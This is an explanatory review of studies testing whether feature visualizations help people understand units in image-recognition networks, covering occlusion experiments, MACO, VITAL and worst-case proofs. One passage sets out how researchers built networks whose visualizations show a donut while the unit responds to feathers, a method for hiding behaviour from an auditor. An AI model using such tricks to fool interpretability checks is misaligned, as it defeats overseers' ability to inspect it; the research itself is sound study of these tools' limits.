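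Zimmermann's team estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units of Inception V1 in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data, including 76,000 responses that had passed their quality checks, so that others could develop automated measures that predict human performance. Developers could then train networks to score well on such a measure. In their own first attempts, the team tried to predict how easy a unit is from how concentrated its activation is within an image and from how rarely it responds, but neither was a useful predictor.

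### Newer visualizations and the challenge to beat photographs

Borowski and colleagues ended their ICLR talk by challenging developers to make interpretability methods that improve on the baseline of natural images. Developers have since produced much clearer synthetic images but, as two recent examples show, they do not always include photographs in their tests with people.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV, changed what the computer optimizes. Ordinary feature visualization looks for the highest activation, which encourages images that repeat whatever the unit responds to. VITAL records how activations in several layers are distributed for real images, such as the 50 image patches that activate a unit most, and adjusts the synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. For units inside the network, it also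 gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response, to keep irrelevant background, such as a lawn behind dogs, out of the picture.

In a study with 58 participants, people rated VITAL's images higher than those of older methods, and their descriptions of the images were closer to the correct category. In a second study, based on the task from Borowski's NeurIPS paper, 42 participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL's images for units inside the network, compared with 89% for MACO, a leading method from 2023, and 87% for the 2017 approach. These results are for only nine units, and neither study had a condition with photographs instead of synthetic images.

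Görgün and colleagues compared their images with photographs in an automated test, in which the model CLIP had to name the category that an image represents. For ResNet-50, CLIP was right for 67% of VITAL's images and 69% of real photographs, compared with 30% for the best older method. For one of the other networks, CLIP did slightly better on VITAL's images than on photographs. But CLIP had to recognize a whole category such as "tiger", while Borowski's participants had to predict the response of a unit inside the network, and a unit may not correspond to any category.

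The evidence for EnergyDPS, a method from May 2026, has the same gap. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated how clearly sets of generated images conveyed a common theme. The images illustrated 100 randomly chosen features that a separate tool had extracted from a network. Both the people and the AI models rated EnergyDPS highest, but the study compared it only with other synthetic methods. The raters also judged only how clear the theme was and did not have to predict what would activate the feature.

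## Testing whether feature visualizations support causal understanding: the NeurIPS study

The ICLR study left open whether participants had learned what makes a unit respond, or only what tends to appear in photographs that activate it. Supporters of feature visualization think synthetic images are better than photographs at showing what causes the response. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017, "Optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations." The optimizer starts from random noise and changes the image only to raise the unit's activation, so in theory everything in the final image is there because the unit responds to it.

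Borowski and her colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2021. They repeated the concern that constraints on the optimization might distort the pictures, and added that knowing where a mathematical function reaches its maximum is generally not enough to describe the function.

According to the contribution statement, Borowski led the project and the preparation of the images, and Zimmermann led the programming and running of the experiment. Wallis first had the idea of testing the claim with human participants. Borowski and Zimmermann analysed the data and wrote the first draft together, and a coin flip decided the order of their names.

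### From the claim to a task

Someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict what happens when the image changes. The researchers changed photographs by covering part of them with a plain square. The square measured 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the picture, and had the average colour of the pixels it hid. For each trial, they took one of the ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most, and a computer searched for the two positions of the square that left the activation highest and lowest. This gave two copies of the photograph. If the original gives an activation of 10 and the copies give 9 and 4, the correct answer is the copy that gives 9, because covering that patch changes the activation less.

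The instructions took participants through an easy example, with a unit that responds to birds:

1. The reference images on the left activate the unit strongly. They are synthetic and contain bird-like shapes.
2. On the right is a photograph of a bird and a dog in water, with two copies below it. The square hides the bird in one copy and the dog in the other.
3. The participant works out what the reference images have in common, which is birds, and looks for the copy in which a bird is still visible. This is the copy with the hidden dog.
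4. The participant clicks a confidence rating below that copy, as in the ICLR task.

In the instructions, the researchers asked which image a machine would favour and did not mention activations. They had placed the squares in this example by hand, and many of the real trials were harder.

Judging the options by their overall resemblance to the reference images could work in the ICLR task, but it is much less useful here because both options are copies of the same photograph.

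### The design and the scores

The experiment covered 18 units of Inception V1, two from each of nine layers. The researchers recruited 323 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected more than 12,000 trials. The main analysis includes 50 participants for each of five conditions. All of them had passed five checks, such as spending enough time on the instructions and answering at least two of three very easy trials correctly. Each participant saw only one kind of reference image and answered 18 main trials. Unlike in the ICLR study, participants got feedback only during practice.

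The table gives the share of correct answers, with margins of two standard errors where the paper's text gives them for a single condition.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

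(The abstract gives 68% for synthetic images.)

Participants did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, but their performance did not differ significantly among the four kinds. The researchers concluded that feature visualizations help a little, but offer no substantial advantage over simple alternatives such as photographs. Given the margins of error, feature visualizations could still be a few percentage points better or worse than the alternatives. The data do not support the idea that synthetic images give people special insight into causes.

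By the know-or-guess estimate used above for the ICLR scores, the rise from 60% to 67% means that the synthetic images let people know the answer instead of guessing in about one trial in seven.

Participants without reference images could beat chance because the photographs themselves contain clues. The researchers therefore tested simple rules that use no information about the unit. One was to choose the copy in which more of the main object is visible. Borowski, Zimmermann and Brendel judged this by eye and replaced their answers with random choices in the roughly one third of trials without a clear main object. This rule was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hides the area with less contrast, such as blue sky. Rules based on the centre of the picture, or on where a computer model predicts people will look, did worse.

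In the appendix, the researchers combined their three judgments of the main object by majority vote, and the first rule then reached 70%, slightly more than participants achieved with any reference images. The comparison is not fair, because three experts voting together have an advantage over one online participant, but it does show how well people can do on this task without knowing anything about the unit.

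### Do the scores measure the method or the participants?

Low scores from paid online workers could mean that they were careless or confused. To check, the group repeated the ICLR task on Mechanical Turk with 260 participants, who were right 84% of the time with photographs and 65% with synthetic images, the same ranking as in the original study. Borowski and Zimmermann, who certainly understood the new task, also answered all its trials and scored only 1 to 6% better than the online participants. However, they were only two people and saw the same photographs several times.

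Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation. Still, the scores measure what people learn from nine images in 4 to 9 seconds per trial on average. A researcher who studies one unit for days, with other tools, might learn more from the same synthetic images.

In the replication of the old task, photographs led by 19 percentage points, and in the new task they had no lead. Part of their earlier advantage may have come from general resemblance between the reference photographs and the correct answer. But the new task was also harder, which left less room for any method to outperform the others.

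### What covering a patch can reveal

Covering a patch tests whether a unit depends on something in that part of the picture, but not how the unit responds if the dog changes colour or a second dog appears. A popular argument for feature visualization is that it can distinguish a unit that responds to an eye from one that responds to a whole dog's face. A square of this size may hide both, so the experiment could miss that distinction. The researchers acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely they could cover the decisive part of an image, and suggest trying more complex interventions.

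The researchers ruled out the possibility that the squares made the photographs so unnatural that the network processed them differently. The network's top five categories with and without the squares agreed for 97.8% of the images.

Participants' performance also varied widely between units. They did well on one with a recognizable yellow and black pattern, and clearly worse than chance on another. They also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

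The reference images could not show everything that affects some units. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units that respond more strongly when something is absent. For example, a unit for Irish setters may be activated by a setter's snout and suppressed by the snout of a different breed. An image that maximizes the unit's activation leaves out the suppressing feature, so a viewer doesn't learn about it. Hesse and colleagues propose also generating images that minimize the activation, as Olah's team had tried in 2017, and interpreting them as pictures of what suppresses the unit. Participants in the NeurIPS study saw only strongly activating reference images. If the best place for the square was over something that suppressed the unit, they could not have learned this from those images.

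### MACO: the same task with a newer method

Two years later, another group used the task to test a new method, MACO. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) was motivated by the observation that the 2017 method produces too much fine, high-frequency detail on modern networks. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude r (how strong it is) and a phase φ (where its peaks lie). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average for ImageNet photographs and searches only for the phases that activate the unit most. The finished image is F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves back together. MACO varies phase because people in earlier experiments relied on it more than on magnitude to recognize objects.

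Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people on the platform Prolific and analysed the answers of 174, after excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. One group saw images from the 2017 method, two groups saw MACO images and a control group saw no reference images. For one of the MACO groups, a transparency mask faded out the less important parts of each image. Each participant completed 57 trials, covering 19 categories in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a newer design that is not a CNN).

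In a pilot study, one square often landed on the background, and participants without reference images were already right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore moved that square to a different object or to another part of the same object.

MACO raised the odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) to about 2.5 times those of the control group when used without the mask and about 2.0 times when used with it. It also did significantly better than the 2017 method, which did not differ significantly from the control. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that the older method does not help people understand deeper models.

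That conclusion is too strong. The differences they report imply that the 2017 method raised the odds by a factor of about 1.3, compared with about 1.35 for the rise from 60% to 67% in the NeurIPS study. The two experiments suggest a similar small benefit, although it was statistically significant only in the NeurIPS study.

There are two other reasons not to treat MACO's success as a reversal of Borowski's result. All the units tested came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a category such as "peacock" or "broccoli", so participants only had to recognize the category. No group saw photographs, either in that experiment or when Görgün and colleagues used the task for VITAL in 2025. It is therefore still unknown whether MACO's images help more than photographs.

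*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the MACO experiment again and adds a caution about the original one. It argues that testing neuron by neuron may not be advisable, citing research by Nelson Elhage and others on networks that spread concepts across several neurons. If a unit responds to a mixture of unrelated things, a participant may fail because the unit has no simple description rather than because the picture is bad.

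### Can a feature visualization be wrong?

Borowski's experiments measured how much people learn from feature visualizations. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether the visualizations are reliable. They thank Borowski, who was not an author, for discussions and feedback.

They began by building networks that produce misleading pictures. In one example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a donut. The trick depends on a small extra network that can tell photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. Let F be the activation of a feather unit, D that of a donut unit, and E the extra network's verdict, 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the deceptive unit computes

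A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k).

If k = 100, F = 8 and D = 5, the first term for a photograph is max(0, −95) = 0 and the second is 8, so the unit copies the feather unit. For a synthetic image, the first term is 5 and the second is max(0, −92) = 0, so it copies the donut unit. Optimizing an image to raise A therefore produces a donut. When the researchers modified every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

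This matters if a company wants to hide something from an outside auditor who relies on feature visualizations, but it doesn't show that feature visualizations of ordinary networks are misleading. To test that, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified Inception V1 processes photographs and synthetic images of the same category. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. But in the first two thirds of the network, the activations for photographs were about as different from those for synthetic images of the same category as from those for photographs of unrelated categories. The similarity rose only in the last third.

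The researchers suggest this may explain why photographs helped Borowski's participants more. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they tested ten categories in the output layer of one network, while Borowski tested units inside the network.

Their last argument is a proof that develops the doubt about maxima from the NeurIPS paper. A simple example is a picture with a single pixel, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Two units have an activation of 0 for black and 1 for white. As the pixel brightens, the first unit stays at 0 until mid-grey and then rises steadily to 1, while the second rises steadily to 1 by mid-grey and stays there. Black and white can serve as the least and most activating pictures for both units, so their visualizations can be identical. Yet for a mid-grey pixel, one activation is 0 and the other is 1. Any prediction based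 on the visualizations is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units, and someone who had seen no visualization could do as well by always predicting 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for neural networks in general. For nearly every unit there is another with the same visualization that behaves very differently, so the visualization alone can't guarantee a correct guess even about whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Among the types of function they considered, a full guarantee exists only for trivial ones, such as a straight-line function of one input.

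The proof concerns only the worst case, so it is compatible with the ICLR result, where participants made similar guesses and were right far more often than chance. It doesn't establish how often trained networks contain units that behave differently from what a viewer expects, and Borowski's participants evidently saw many that behaved as expected. The argument also applies to strongly activating photographs, so it is no reason to prefer them to synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining the visualizations with other methods, including photographs.

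The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception V1, using the human scores from Zimmermann's 2023 study of larger networks. They started the optimization from photographs and measured how sharply its path turned. People did better on units whose path was straighter in its first few steps (a correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and score). A measure of the whole path's straightness showed no such relationship, and they call the evidence very preliminary.
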